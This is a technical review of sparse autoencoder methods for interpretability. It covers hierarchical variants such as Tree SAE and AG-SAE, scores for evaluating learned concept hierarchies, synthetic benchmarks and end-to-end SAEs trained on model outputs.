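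The condition still has a weakness, because the probe learns the child's concept from the child's own firings. If the child fires on the wrong inputs, the parent has to match the wrong concept.

### Tree SAE

Tree SAE has a single dictionary divided into levels. Latents in the top level can fire freely. Every other latent has one parent in some higher level, and a gate silences it whenever that parent is inactive:

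$$z_c \leftarrow z_c \cdot \mathbf{1}[z_p > 0].$$

This fixes coverage at 100%, as in H-SAE (Muchane et al.). Unlike in H-SAE, each child takes the whole activation as input, several children of one parent can fire together, and a child can have its own children.

With the gate alone, a parent could switch its children on and off without contributing to the reconstruction. To prevent this, Cao and colleagues use the Matryoshka loss, which adds up the reconstruction errors of the top level alone, the top two levels, and so on. They analyze a single parent and child whose directions are perpendicular and together can reproduce the activation $d^*$ exactly. If $S_p = d_p \cdot d^*$ and $S_c = d_c \cdot d^*$, then $S_p^2 + S_c^2 = 1$. The full reconstruction has zero error however the activation is divided between them, even when $S_p = 0$ and the parent contributes nothing. The best reconstruction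 from the parent alone has an error of $1 - S_p^2$, so the Matryoshka loss falls as the parent contributes more.

On its own, this pressure would turn the parent into a copy of the child's concept. In practice, the parent also has to reconstruct inputs on which its other children fire, so it becomes a compromise among them instead. This is how hedging arises, and none of the paper's tests measures it.

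A fixed tree wastes latents, because a child whose parent rarely fires gets little training. Tree SAE therefore reassigns dead children, meaning those that have not fired for 10 million tokens. For each parent, it adds up the training loss on the inputs where that parent fires. It then assigns the dead children one at a time, each to the parent that would have the most loss per child after receiving it.

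For example, if three parents have total losses of 60, 30 and 10 and there are six children to place, the first parent receives four children and the second receives two. Each child's share of its parent's loss is then 15. The third parent receives none because its first child would have a share of only 10. Halfway through training, any children that are still dead move to the top level, where no gate can turn them off.

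In a four-level Tree SAE, reallocation brought the share of dead latents close to zero at every level. Without it, 8% of the latents at one level stayed dead. That experiment also used an extra loss term to revive dead latents at every level. The main runs used the term only at the top level, which improved reconstruction but left more latents dead. This explains why Cao and colleagues still acknowledge that Tree SAEs have many more dead latents than other designs. They doubt that better reallocation would solve the problem, and suggest replacing the all-or-nothing gate with a soft one.

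### Tree SAE on GPT-2 small

The main comparison used layer 5 of GPT-2 small, with 24,576 latents and an $L_0$ between 32 and 80. On the first-letter tests, Tree SAEs and Matryoshka SAEs both showed much less splitting and absorption than TopK SAEs. Matching-pursuit SAEs did significantly worse than TopK on both measures. This seriously weakens the case for matching pursuit as a remedy for absorption, since its earlier success was on synthetic data.

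Cao and colleagues measured composition by how similar each latent's direction is to its nearest neighbour's. Composition was slightly higher in Tree SAEs than in Matryoshka SAEs, and much higher in TopK and matching pursuit SAEs. Tree SAEs reconstructed activations clearly better than Matryoshka and TopK SAEs. Matching pursuit SAEs reconstructed them best of all, but their latents were the hardest to label. Tree SAEs beat Matryoshka SAEs on most tests with a dictionary of 6,144 latents and roughly matched them with 49,152.

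To count hierarchical pairs, they sampled 100 parents from each SAE and checked how many of their proposed children met both conditions. Tree SAEs had substantially more of these pairs than any other design. This held whether the proposed children came from the tree or from a search based on correlations between firings, and the tree was slightly more accurate than the search. Children of the same parent fired together less than 3% of the time, so they seem to split their parent's cases between them.

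The count shows that training achieved its aim, but it favours Tree SAEs because their gate guarantees one condition and their loss encourages the other, the reconstruction condition. Some pairs in the tree still fail the reconstruction condition. A fairer comparison would use criteria that none of the SAEs was trained to meet. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) offers a protocol with seven scores for this purpose.

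### What a tree cannot express

Both methods allow at most one parent per latent. A latent for blue squares would have to go under "blue" or under "square", and either choice leaves out half of its meaning. An early post, *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, linked latents across SAEs of different sizes and often found latents with more than one parent. It kept only the strongest parent to make the diagrams readable, and warned that this "obscures the true structure".

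The adaptive graph SAE (AG-SAE) of Shen and colleagues allows each latent zero to three parents. Choosing the parents one at a time would be risky, since a latent may correlate with many others that add nothing to one another. AG-SAE therefore compares whole sets of parents. For a child $c$ and a candidate set $P$, the main score is

$$S_{\text{rep}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert z_c d_c - \sum_{p \in P} z_p d_p \big\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z_c d_c \rVert^2},$$

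averaged over inputs on which the child fires. It is 1 if the parents' outputs add up exactly to the child's output, and 0 for the empty set. A set has to meet four requirements:

1. All its parents fire together on at least 40% of the child's firings.
2. Its score exceeds a threshold based on random and deliberately wrong parents.
3. Its score beats every smaller set drawn from the same parents, and every other candidate set of the same size, by at least 0.001.
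4. Adding the child to the parents lowers the reconstruction error by at least 0.03% of the error with no latents at all.

The third requirement removes parents that contribute nothing, and the fourth removes children that merely copy their parents. AG-SAE then accepts the sets in order of score, skipping any that would make a latent its own ancestor.

The score depends on how the SAE divides content between parent and child. Suppose the animal latent outputs $a$. An elephant latent that outputs $a + e$ gets a score of $1 - 1/2 = 0.5$. If it outputs only $e$, its score is $1 - 2/1 = -1$, and AG-SAE rejects the link. So the method finds children that repeat their parents' content and misses those that only add to it. This suits its setup on language models, which uses four SAEs that each reconstruct the input separately and allows links between any of them. The SAEs are the same sizes as those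 in HSAE (Luo et al.).

### Using the graph to retrain the SAE

Once AG-SAE has a graph, it uses the graph to change the latents. An added loss strengthens the links by rewarding the properties used for selection. Two further steps address absorption and missing latents.

The step against absorption splits each child's direction into a part along its parents' directions and a remainder. In the absorbing code, the elephant latent outputs $a + e$ and the animal latent is inactive. The split rewrites this sum as $1 \cdot a + 1 \cdot e$, where the animal latent outputs the first term and the elephant latent outputs the second. During training, AG-SAE ties the shared part of the child to the parent's direction, so that errors in that part also update the parent. When Shen and colleagues applied the step on its own, once, to a trained SAE, the absorption score fell from 42% to 28%, while reconstruction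 and $L_0$ hardly changed.

In the other step, AG-SAE looks for errors that recur whenever a child and all its parents are active. If these errors keep pointing in one direction, it reuses an existing latent for that direction or adds a new one. It then discards the graph, chooses all the parent sets again, and repeats the process until little changes from one cycle to the next. On Gemma-2-2B, this took five cycles, and about 3% of latents got a different parent set in the last one.

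The final graph covers 30,720 latents, nearly two thirds of which have no links. Another 12% have children but no parents, 18% have one parent, and 5% have several. Among latents with any parent, almost a quarter have more than one. That share was similar on medical abstracts and rose to a third on the model Qwen3.5-2B. In 28% of the links, the parent is in a larger SAE than the child, so dictionary size is only a rough guide to how general a latent is.

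Shen and colleagues look most closely at a latent for appellants, the people who bring an appeal in court. Its three parents respond to appellate language, to forms of the words "appeal" and "appellant", and to the parties in a lawsuit. All three were active on 442 of the 484 tokens where the child fired, and on only six other tokens out of nearly five million. Each parent alone is much less specific, with at most 38% of its firings coinciding with the child's. With fitted weights, the three parents explain 55% of the child's output, compared with 45% for the best pair and 25% for the best single parent.

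A tree would clearly distort this relation, but the relation also looks like feature composition. A latent for French recipes would be a valid child of "French" and "cooking" even if the network stored only the two separate concepts. The graph can therefore describe such a latent correctly without showing that the network uses the combination.

### How reliable the learned links are

Shen and colleagues first tested AG-SAE on synthetic data with 24 features, of which eight had no parent, eight had one and eight had two. AG-SAE recovered every feature and every parent set, and it rejected all 32 false links prepared as traps. HSAE (Luo et al.) found 23 of the features and Tree SAE found ten, but each found only two of the eight single-parent links. Both methods use trees, which can represent single-parent links but not two-parent sets, so their failures on single parents are more informative.

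The synthetic data suit AG-SAE, however, because the researchers deliberately gave related features correlated directions. For one parent and one child of equal strength, $S_{\text{rep}}$ is positive only if the cosine similarity of their directions is above 0.5. The researchers didn't test the perpendicular geometry that Park and colleagues describe.

On layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, they applied three tests to samples of links. In the first, the parent has to predict the child's output on new data better than no parent or a rival parent does. The second requires the child to improve the reconstruction beyond what its parent achieves. In the third, a language model that doesn't know which method produced the link judges whether the child's meaning is a special case of the parent's. These are the pass rates for links with a single parent:

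| Method | Parent predicts child | Child adds something | Judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG-SAE | 99.8% | 97.0% | 76.9% |
| HSAE (Luo et al.) | 92.9% | 92.1% | 56.9% |
| Ordinary SAEs, linked after training | 71.5% | 75.5% | 69.1% |
| Matryoshka SAE, linked after training | 60.4% | 66.3% | 30.4% |
| Tree SAE | 24.6% | 24.1% | 23.3% |

The first two tests closely resemble the rules AG-SAE uses to choose its links, so its near-perfect scores mostly show that the links also hold on new text. The prediction test is also unfair to Tree SAE. Tree SAE's children supply what their parents lack, and on GPT-2 the average overlap between a parent's direction and its child's was only 0.044. A parent whose direction is perpendicular to its child's cannot predict the child's output, even when the relation is sound.

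The judge's verdict doesn't depend on directions and is the best evidence of the three. Tree SAE did poorly, at least in this reimplementation, with the judge rejecting more than three quarters of its links as pairs of a general and a specific feature. AG-SAE beat ordinary SAEs with links added afterwards by less than eight percentage points on links with a single parent, and by more on links with several parents (75% against 58%).

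HSAE (Luo et al.) does worse here than ordinary SAEs linked after training, the reverse of what Luo and colleagues found. The two comparisons used different rules to link the ordinary SAEs' latents. Luo and colleagues applied their own rule, which gives 80% of latents a parent, while Shen and colleagues kept only links above a fixed score. Being more selective raises the pass rate, and AG-SAE is also selective, with parents for only about 7,100 latents compared with about 23,000 in HSAE (Luo et al.). If the sampled rates hold throughout, the judge would accept roughly 5,400 of AG-SAE's parent sets and 13,000 of the links in HSAE (Luo et al.). AG-SAE's individual links are more trustworthy, but it may miss many real relations.

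HSAE (Luo et al.) also had a short joint training phase in this comparison. It started from fully trained SAEs and trained for 20,000 more steps, enough for only about four revisions of its links. Even so, its absorption score was 10%, against 51% for the ordinary SAEs. This independently supports the drop in absorption that Luo et al. reported.

AG-SAE's absorption score was 9%, and Tree SAE had the lowest at 5%. Shen and colleagues discount Tree SAE's score because its $L_0$ was about 41 instead of 50. That reasoning is doubtful, since Chanin and colleagues and SAEBench both found more absorption in sparser SAEs. Tree SAE had very low absorption but poor links, which shows that an SAE can keep its general latents intact without learning which specific latents belong under them.

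### Stronger effects on spelling

Shen and colleagues also tested whether AG-SAE's latents have more influence on the model. For each letter of the alphabet, they found the latent that best detects words starting with that letter. They added the latent's direction on words that start with other letters, and ablated the latent on words that start with the letter. They measured the effect as the change in the model's score for the letter relative to its average score for the other 25.

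Adding the latent raised the score by 4.79 on average, compared with 4.22 for ordinary SAEs. Ablating it lowered the score by 3.91, compared with 3.23. Both effects were larger than those of ordinary SAEs for 21 of the 26 letters. Random directions and unrelated latents of matching size had almost no effect.

A control experiment ruled out extra training as the reason for the improvement. Starting from one partly trained SAE, the researchers continued with either AG-SAE or ordinary training for 40,000 steps and followed 13 latents. The weaker of each latent's two effects grew by 0.87 under AG-SAE and shrank by about 0.2 under ordinary training. The experiment tested AG-SAE as a whole, so it doesn't show whether the improvement came from the parent links or from the added latents and losses. Spelling is also the task on which absorption is best documented, so a method that returns letter information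 to the letter latents should do well there. The gain may be smaller for concepts that ordinary SAEs absorb less.

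## Tests of the learned hierarchies

Many of the tests in the previous section favour the method being tested, because its training rewards what the test measures. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, instead apply one set of scores to six kinds of SAE developed by other groups: a flat TopK SAE, EWG-SAE, MP-SAE, H-SAE (Muchane et al.), a Matryoshka SAE that nests dictionaries (Bussmann et al.) and a Matryoshka SAE that nests the number of active latents (Zaigrajew et al.). All six learn from image representations.

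### Seven scores for a hierarchy

Three of the scores concern what the latents mean:

- **Monosemanticity** is the average similarity between the images that activate a latent, with more weight on images that activate it strongly.
- **Hierarchical abstractness** is the share of links in which the child has a higher monosemanticity score than its parent. It assumes that a more specific latent fires on more similar images.
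- **Sibling similarity** is the average similarity between the children of one parent, based on the images that activate each child most.

The other four concern how parents and children fire on individual images. Let $a_p$ and $a_c$ be the values of a parent and a child on an image.

- **Activation implication** is $P(a_p > 0 \mid a_c > 0)$, which is the same as activation coverage.
- **Activation dominance** is $P(a_p \ge a_c \mid a_p > 0,\ a_c > 0)$. Evidence for a corgi is also evidence for a dog, so the parent should usually be at least as strong as the child.
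- **Refinement frequency** is the share of the parent's firings on which at least one child also fires.
- **Conditional correlation** is $\rho\,(a_p,\ \max_c a_c)$, calculated over the images on which at least one child fires. Here $\rho$ is Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings instead of raw values.

An invented example has a "dog" parent with two children:

| Image | Dog | Corgi | Poodle |
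|---|---|---|---|
| Corgi behind a fence | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Corgi in a park | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Poodle | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Corgi on a sofa | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Corgi portrait | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Greyhound | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The corgi latent fires on four images and the dog latent fires on three of those, so activation implication for the link between them is 0.75. On two of the three shared images, the dog latent fires at least as strongly as the corgi latent, so dominance is 0.67. Both scores are 1 for the poodle link. The dog latent fires on five images, and at least one of its child latents fires on four of those, so refinement frequency is 0.8.

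The greyhound activates no child, so it doesn't count towards the conditional correlation. On the other five images, the dog latent's values are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 0, and the strongest child's are 1, 3, 2, 4 and 5. The squared differences between their ranks add up to 38, so

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 38}{5\,(5^2 - 1)} = -0.9 .$$

Without the portrait, activation implication would be perfect for both links, but the correlation would still be −0.8. In this pattern, which Grandien and colleagues call soft absorption, the parent weakens as its child fires more strongly, but both remain active, so activation coverage cannot detect it.

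The elephant example shows how soft absorption can arise. Suppose the network represents "elephant" with varying strength $s$, so that the activation is $a + s\,e$. In the intermediate codes described earlier, the animal latent has encoder weights $a - \delta e$, and its value is

$$(a - \delta e)\cdot(a + s\,e) = 1 - \delta s .$$

The elephant latent has activation $s$ and direction $e + \delta a$, so the reconstruction is exact as long as $\delta s$ is at most 1. The animal latent's activation falls steadily as $s$ grows and reaches zero at $s = 1/\delta$. In this example, the same code produces either soft or ordinary absorption, depending on the strength of the child feature.

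### Building a graph from an SAE

Of the six designs, only H-SAE (Muchane et al.) records each latent's parent. For the others, Grandien and colleagues build the links after training, using a method from Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*. They make latent A the parent of latent B if A is active on at least 90% of B's firings, counting strong firings more heavily. They then remove latents that rarely fire, small isolated groups of latents, latents with an implausible number of children, and links that a longer path already implies.

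These links rest on activation coverage alone, which can connect unrelated latents, as the Tree SAE paper showed. Wittenmayer and colleagues warn that false links can also arise when each activation describes a whole image. For example, "cow" and "field" may look like parent and child because cows usually stand in fields, so they train on small patches of each image. Grandien and colleagues use whole-image embeddings from CLIP and DINOv2, a model trained on images without captions, so this error could affect their results. They found similar trends with patches from the multimodal language model Gemma-4 E2B, however, so false links of this kind probably don't explain the differences between SAEs.

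Each SAE has about 6,140 latents, 64 of which are active on each input. Grandien and colleagues build the links from one part of a large set of captioned web images and calculate the scores on another. These are the graphs for CLIP, averaged over three training runs:

| SAE | Latents in the graph | Links | Latents at level 3 or deeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 3,011 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 2,641 | 3 |
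| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 1,683 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 6,170 | 1,147 |
| H-SAE (Muchane et al.) | 6,137 | 5,776 | 0 |
| MP-SAE | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### What the comparison found

The flat TopK SAE already supports sensible groups. About a third of its latents enter the graph, children are usually more specific than their parents, and siblings resemble each other. But parents often fire without any child, and the activation strengths of parents and children are largely inconsistent with each other. EWG-SAE, which adds a graded penalty, did no better and often slightly worse.

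The Matryoshka SAE with nested dictionaries coordinated parents and children better, but most of its latents were broad, and its children were hardly more specific than their parents. Only the version with nested sparsity produced a graph with many latents beyond the second level. For example, it had a "birds" latent with a child for chickens, which had children for roosters, hens and eggs. The "birds" family also included angels, presumably because they have wings.

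This success is surprising, because the nested-sparsity loss does not protect general latents from absorption. The training settings probably explain it. Grandien and colleagues trained this SAE at eight sparsity levels, from 64 active latents up to all 6,144. At the levels that allow more active latents, a parent can fire alongside its child with almost no downside.

The extra depth also adds many near-duplicate latents alongside finer concepts. Grandien and colleagues measured how often sibling latents fire on the same images, as a share of the images on which either fires. The average was 0.32 for nested sparsity on CLIP and at most 0.024 for the other SAEs with a graph. About 1,700 of the nested-sparsity latents, roughly half the graph, overlap by more than 0.5 with their closest sibling. The overlap is small at the top level and large below it, but latents become clearly more specific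 only between the first level and the second.

MP-SAE gave an empty graph on CLIP, because no latent fired consistently enough with another. Linking latents by the similarity of their activations did produce a graph, but its parents were active on only 12% of their children's firings. When both fired, the parent was at least as strong 94% of the time, so the dominance score would look excellent on its own. MP-SAE also had the lowest reconstruction error on all three models. These graph results are further evidence against matching pursuit as a way to find hierarchies, although Grandien and colleagues fixed the number of steps at 64, whereas Costa and colleagues' synthetic test had no sparsity target.

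Soft absorption appeared in every design with a graph. Each SAE had a positive average conditional correlation, but also many families with a negative one, in which the parent weakened as its children grew stronger. Grandien and colleagues suggest that future methods may have to relax their sparsity constraints. A penalty on latents' values rewards soft absorption, since the intermediate code saves $\delta s$ on every elephant. It is less clear why TopK SAEs show it, because a weak parent counts as one of the $k$ active latents just as a strong one does. A negative correlation might also come from the image model itself, if it represents "dog" more weakly when the breed is obvious, and we can't tell these explanations apart from the scores.

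### Two views of H-SAE

H-SAE (Muchane et al.) has perfect activation implication and frequent refinement by design. But its abstractness score is close to zero, so by that measure its children are almost never more specific than their parents. The score would be about 0.5 if children and parents had random monosemanticity scores.

The children mostly lack a clear meaning, though, and are not really more general than their parents. Grandien and colleagues show a parent for the environment and pollution, and another for kitchens and living rooms. Both parents are fairly coherent, but their children have no clear connection to them, and some children's top images have nothing visible in common. A child that fires on a random mix of images gets a low monosemanticity score, so it counts as very general under the abstractness score.

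Muchane and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about language, citing examples such as the family of question words. Their choice of examples may explain part of the difference. For clarity, they showed only cases in which the child fires strongly, whereas the image study averaged its scores over the whole hierarchy. An SAE can contain some convincing families even if its average child is poor.

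The two SAEs also differ in scale. Grandien and colleagues gave theirs 361 parents, to match the total size of the other dictionaries. With 32 parents active on each image, the average parent fires on about 9% of all images, compared with 0.2% of tokens in the language version with about 16,000 parents. Dividing 9% of all images among sixteen children is much harder than dividing the uses of question words among them. The image version also kept several training settings from the language version, which may not suit CLIP or DINOv2. The image results are good evidence that the architecture doesn't guarantee meaningful children, but weak evidence about the original language SAEs.

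The comparison also bears on the lower reconstruction error that Muchane and colleagues reported, against a flat SAE with fewer active latents. Grandien and colleagues gave both designs 64 active latents and nearly the same number of latents in total. The advantage disappeared:

| Variance left unexplained | CLIP | DINOv2 | Gemma-4 E2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat TopK SAE | 11.0% | 20.3% | 19.2% |
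| H-SAE (Muchane et al.) | 11.5% | 26.5% | 21.7% |

This supports the suspicion that much of the original gain came from extra capacity rather than hierarchy, though the differences in data and scale leave some doubt.

### How well the proxy measures specificity

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) introduced the monosemanticity score in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. They showed people the top images for two latents and asked which set was more focused on one thing. People chose the set with the higher score 79% of the time. This rose to 93.5% when the two scores were far apart, but fell to 55.7%, barely above chance, when they differed by less than 0.1. The abstractness score counts every difference between the parent's score and the child's, however small, so many of its individual comparisons may be unreliable.

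Grandien and colleagues checked the abstractness score on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose 1,000 classes belong to the WordNet hierarchy. They treated each category as a latent that fires on exactly the images in that category. The score put 94% of the parent–child pairs in the correct order. It therefore works well for clean categories, but the check doesn't cover latents that fire on a mixture of things, and the score is misleading for such latents in H-SAE.

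A hierarchy can also look wrong to a person even when it follows the network closely. The nested-sparsity SAE on CLIP had a "pool" latent with children for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. CLIP probably places these images close together because it learned from captions and they share a word. An SAE that separated them would match a human taxonomy better but might describe CLIP less accurately.

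### Comparing latents with WordNet

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, compared latents directly with the ImageNet hierarchy. They trained a flat ReLU SAE with 12,288 latents on each of DINOv2's 40 layers. For each latent, they listed the ImageNet classes that activate it and found the smallest WordNet category containing them all. They then calculated

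$$\text{category coverage} = \frac{\text{classes that activate the latent}}{\text{ImageNet classes in that category}} .$$

One latent in layer 24 fired on seven kinds of bird, for example, and had a coverage of 0.119, because ImageNet has about 59 bird classes. A latent that fires on every whale class and nothing else has a coverage of 1. (This is unrelated to activation coverage, which compares two latents.)

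In layer 24, most latents fired either on a single class or on many unrelated ones. In layer 36, 90 latents fired on several classes and completely covered a category, such as whales, woodwind instruments, warships, or sharks and rays. These results show better alignment with the hierarchy in the later layer, although the paper's discussion says early layers align better. Zhang and colleagues found a loosely similar pattern in the language model Pythia-160m, where the family structure they measured was absent in layer 3, strong in layers 6 and 11, and weaker in layer 9.

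Ninety latents are less than 1% of the dictionary, but chance would produce far fewer. In the follow-up paper *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) counted latents with coverage above 0.99 across all layers. They found 479 in the SAEs, 6 among the same number of random directions, and none among DINOv2's own coordinates, though there are only an eighth as many of these. The measure is also strict. If a whale latent also fires on one musical instrument, the smallest category containing both is very large, and the latent's coverage drops to almost zero.

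A latent that covers every whale class has not lost any of them to a more specific latent, so these 90 latents show no absorption at the level of whole classes. This fits the evidence that flat SAEs learn some usable general concepts. But the study doesn't test parent–child links, such as whether an orca latent fires together with the whale latent.

Pach and colleagues compared the levels of a Matryoshka SAE with a taxonomy. They trained the SAE on photographs of plants and animals, and set the sizes of its five nested dictionaries to match the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families. For each latent, they measured how deep in the taxonomy the species in the images that activate it most share an ancestor. The average depths, from the smallest dictionary to the latents added last, were 3.33, 2.92, 3.85, 3.86 and 4.06. Later latents tend to be more specific, but the averages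 span little more than one step of the taxonomy, and even the earliest latents are much narrower than a kingdom.

### Synthetic hierarchies with known features

With synthetic data, researchers can compare latents directly with the true features. The most pessimistic result is still Plascencia's, in which SAEs reconstructed well but missed most features, a state he calls the "diffuse phase". He arranged the features in pairs and varied the share of pairs in which one feature could fire only with the other. Hierarchy made little difference. Counting a match as a cosine similarity of at least 0.95, the best settings in the larger set of 3,300 runs matched 4.6% of the features when no pairs were nested and 4.5% when all were.

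Nesting also made the child features 32 times rarer, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of hierarchy. Doubling the training time in one setting changed almost nothing. Doubling the dictionary from 256 to 512 latents helped more, but only raised the share of matched features from 0.1% to 3.6%. Plascencia points out that hierarchical methods assume that latents roughly match features, and have little to organise when they don't.

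Sparser SAEs do much better on a larger benchmark, *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026). Its data were generated from 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about two thirds of the features arranged in trees of general and specific features. The SAEs had 4,096 latents, with between 15 and 45 active at once, close to the 34 features active in the data. *SynthSAEBench* scored each latent as a detector of the true feature it matched best. Matryoshka SAEs, which have nested dictionaries, had the highest F1 score, about 0.88, and kept their lead when the trees were deeper. Linear probes trained on the true labels reached 0.97, so the SAEs missed some of the available information.

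Matching pursuit reconstructed these data best but had poor latents, as on the image models. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, matching pursuit's reconstruction improved but its latents got worse. They conclude that it exploits chance overlaps between directions, which let a more flexible encoder lower the error without finding the features.

Whether Matryoshka SAEs outperform other SAEs depends on the data. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a Matryoshka SAE recovered almost none of the 3,200 known directions in the first section's test, which had no hierarchy and on which plain TopK succeeded. Shi and colleagues caution that recovery rates from different generators and matching rules are not comparable. The reversal in ranking is still informative because the nested loss builds in the assumption that features are hierarchical.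 It seems to help when features form trees, but researchers don't know how many of a language model's features do.

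## Training on the network's output and its gradients

Causal SAEs take into account how much each part of an activation affects the network's output, which reconstruction error doesn't measure. This doesn't require assuming that the network's features are hierarchical.

### What reconstruction error overlooks

Suppose that an activation has two coordinates and that the network uses it to choose between "are" and "is" as the next word. The first coordinate, $u$, records how far into the text the word is. The second, $v$, is positive after a plural subject and negative after a singular one. The log-odds of "are" (the logarithm of its probability divided by that of "is") are $0.1u + 4v$. A plural subject with the activation (3, 0.5) gives log-odds of 2.3, or a 91% probability of "are". An SAE that can use only one direction here has two options:

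| Direction kept | Reconstruction | Squared error | Probability of "are" | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ | (3, 0) | 0.25 | 57% | 0.277 |
| $v$ | (0, 0.5) | 9 | 88% | 0.004 |

Keeping $u$ makes the squared error 36 times smaller but loses almost all the information about the verb, whereas keeping $v$ leaves the prediction nearly unchanged.

*Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) found a similar mismatch in real language models. Adding random vectors to the models' activations changed the prediction loss by an amount only weakly related to the vectors' size. The change could vary by as much as three orders of magnitude depending on the vector's direction.

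The part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct can therefore matter more than its size suggests. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) treated this remainder, $x - \hat{x}$, as a separate component of the network and called it the SAE error term. They trained SAEs throughout the small language model Pythia-70M, where the error terms accounted for 1 to 15% of the variance. They looked for circuits, which are small sets of latents and error terms that together explain a behaviour, such as making a verb agree with its subject.

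Testing every component separately would take too long, so they used attribution. Let $m$ be the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is", and let $a$ be the value of some component. To estimate the effect of changing $a$ from its value on "The teacher" to its value on "The teachers", they calculated

$$\nabla_a m \cdot (a_{\text{teachers}} - a_{\text{teacher}}) .$$

In the two-coordinate example, the gradient of the log-odds with respect to $v$ is 4, so the estimated effect of raising $v$ from −0.5 to 0.5 is also 4. This estimate is exact because the log-odds are linear in $v$, but in a real network it is an approximation.

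Circuits of fewer than 100 components explained most of Pythia-70M's performance on verb agreement, whereas explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. The comparison favours the circuits, because an error term counts as one component but is a whole vector that can carry anything the SAE missed. When Marks and colleagues removed the error terms of the residual stream (the activation vector that passes from layer to layer), performance dropped sharply. Removing the error terms of the MLP and attention outputs did less damage. The experiment removed errors at several layers at once, so some of the damage may have accumulated across layers. The results are still good evidence that the SAEs missed information that the model uses.

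Researchers still face this problem. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) builds circuits from the public Gemma Scope SAEs, but adds the error terms back and holds them fixed so that the model's output doesn't change. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) points out that intervening on latents cannot affect what is in the error term.

The damage from what the reconstruction misses can vary a lot with depth. In examples from *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026), using the reconstruction at layer 12 gave a KL divergence above 7.5, and the model predicted an exclamation mark instead of, for example, "silent". At layer 24, the divergence was as low as 0.01.

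### End-to-end SAEs

The most direct remedy is to train the SAE on the network's output. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, do this in three steps:

1. They run the network on a text and record its predictions.
2. They run it again with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the activation at one layer.
3. They adjust the SAE to bring the second set of predictions closer to the first, while the network's own weights stay frozen.

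The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} = \mathrm{KL} + \varphi \sum_i |z_i| ,$$

where KL is the divergence between the two sets of predictions and $\varphi$ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. Nothing in this loss compares $\hat{x}$ with $x$. In the two-coordinate example, it favours keeping $v$.

A second version also compares the activations at later layers. If the SAE sits at layer $l$ of a network with $L$ layers, the loss is

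$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} + \frac{\beta}{L - l} \sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1} \lVert \hat{x}^{(k)} - x^{(k)} \rVert^2 ,$$

where $x^{(k)}$ is the original activation at layer $k$ and $\hat{x}^{(k)}$ is the activation there after the replacement. The sum starts one layer after the SAE, so the SAE can still drop a direction that has no effect further on.

Braun and colleagues trained all three kinds of SAE on GPT-2 small, starting with 46,080 latents each and using about 400 million tokens. These are their results for layer 6, where GPT-2's own prediction loss is 3.139:

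| SAE trained on | $L_0$ | Latents in use | Downstream loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction, weaker penalty | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Reconstruction, stronger penalty | 42.8 | 21,000 | 0.228 |
| Output, weaker penalty | 39.7 | 25,000 | 0.099 |
| Output, stronger penalty | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Output and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

At a downstream loss of about 0.145, the end-to-end SAE needed only 27.5 active latents per token, compared with 69.4 for the ordinary one. Layers 2 and 10 showed the same pattern. Giving the ordinary SAE twice the data or a dictionary two thirds larger made no noticeable difference. At similar sparsity, an automatic judge found the later-layer version's latents as easy to label as the ordinary SAE's. The main drawback of end-to-end training was that it took 2 to 3.5 times as long.

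An SAE trained on the network's output should do well on downstream loss, but the size of the effect suggests that many active latents in an ordinary SAE contribute little to the output. The smaller number of latents in use is weaker evidence, because some of the reduction may come from the optimisation rather than the new training objective. Braun and colleagues found that a higher learning rate also reduces this number for every kind of SAE, and in layer 6 the later-layer version had much larger training gradients than the ordinary SAE.

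Layer 10 contains a real case like the two-coordinate example. The direction in which its activations vary most takes extreme values at the first token of a text. At later positions, the ordinary SAE reproduced this direction well, but the later-layer version reproduced it badly, with a correlation of only 0.26. When Braun and colleagues replaced the direction's value at those positions with the value from another text, the KL divergence was only 0.01, less than for any of the other 29 highest-variance directions they tested. The ordinary SAE had a cluster of 593 latents that pointed partly away from this direction, and the end-to-end SAE had two in the same region.

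End-to-end training may also reduce feature splitting. In layer 6, the ordinary SAE had separate latents for "by" in phrases such as "led by", "killed by" and "Posted by", while the later-layer version had latents that fired on "by" or "from" in many contexts. The later-layer version's directions were also slightly less similar to their nearest neighbours. But in a region of latents that fire mostly on the marker between documents, the end-to-end SAE had 48 latents and the ordinary SAE had only two. These examples come from regions of a visual map of the latents, so we can't tell from them how common each difference is.

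### The right output by a different route

The output alone doesn't determine which directions the SAE should learn. Suppose the activation has a third coordinate, $w$, which is always zero on real text, and the log-odds of "are" equal $0.1u + 4v + 4w$. An SAE could reconstruct the activation (3, 0.5, 0) as (3, 0, 0.5). The network's prediction would be the same, but the SAE would represent a plural subject with a direction that the network never uses on real text.

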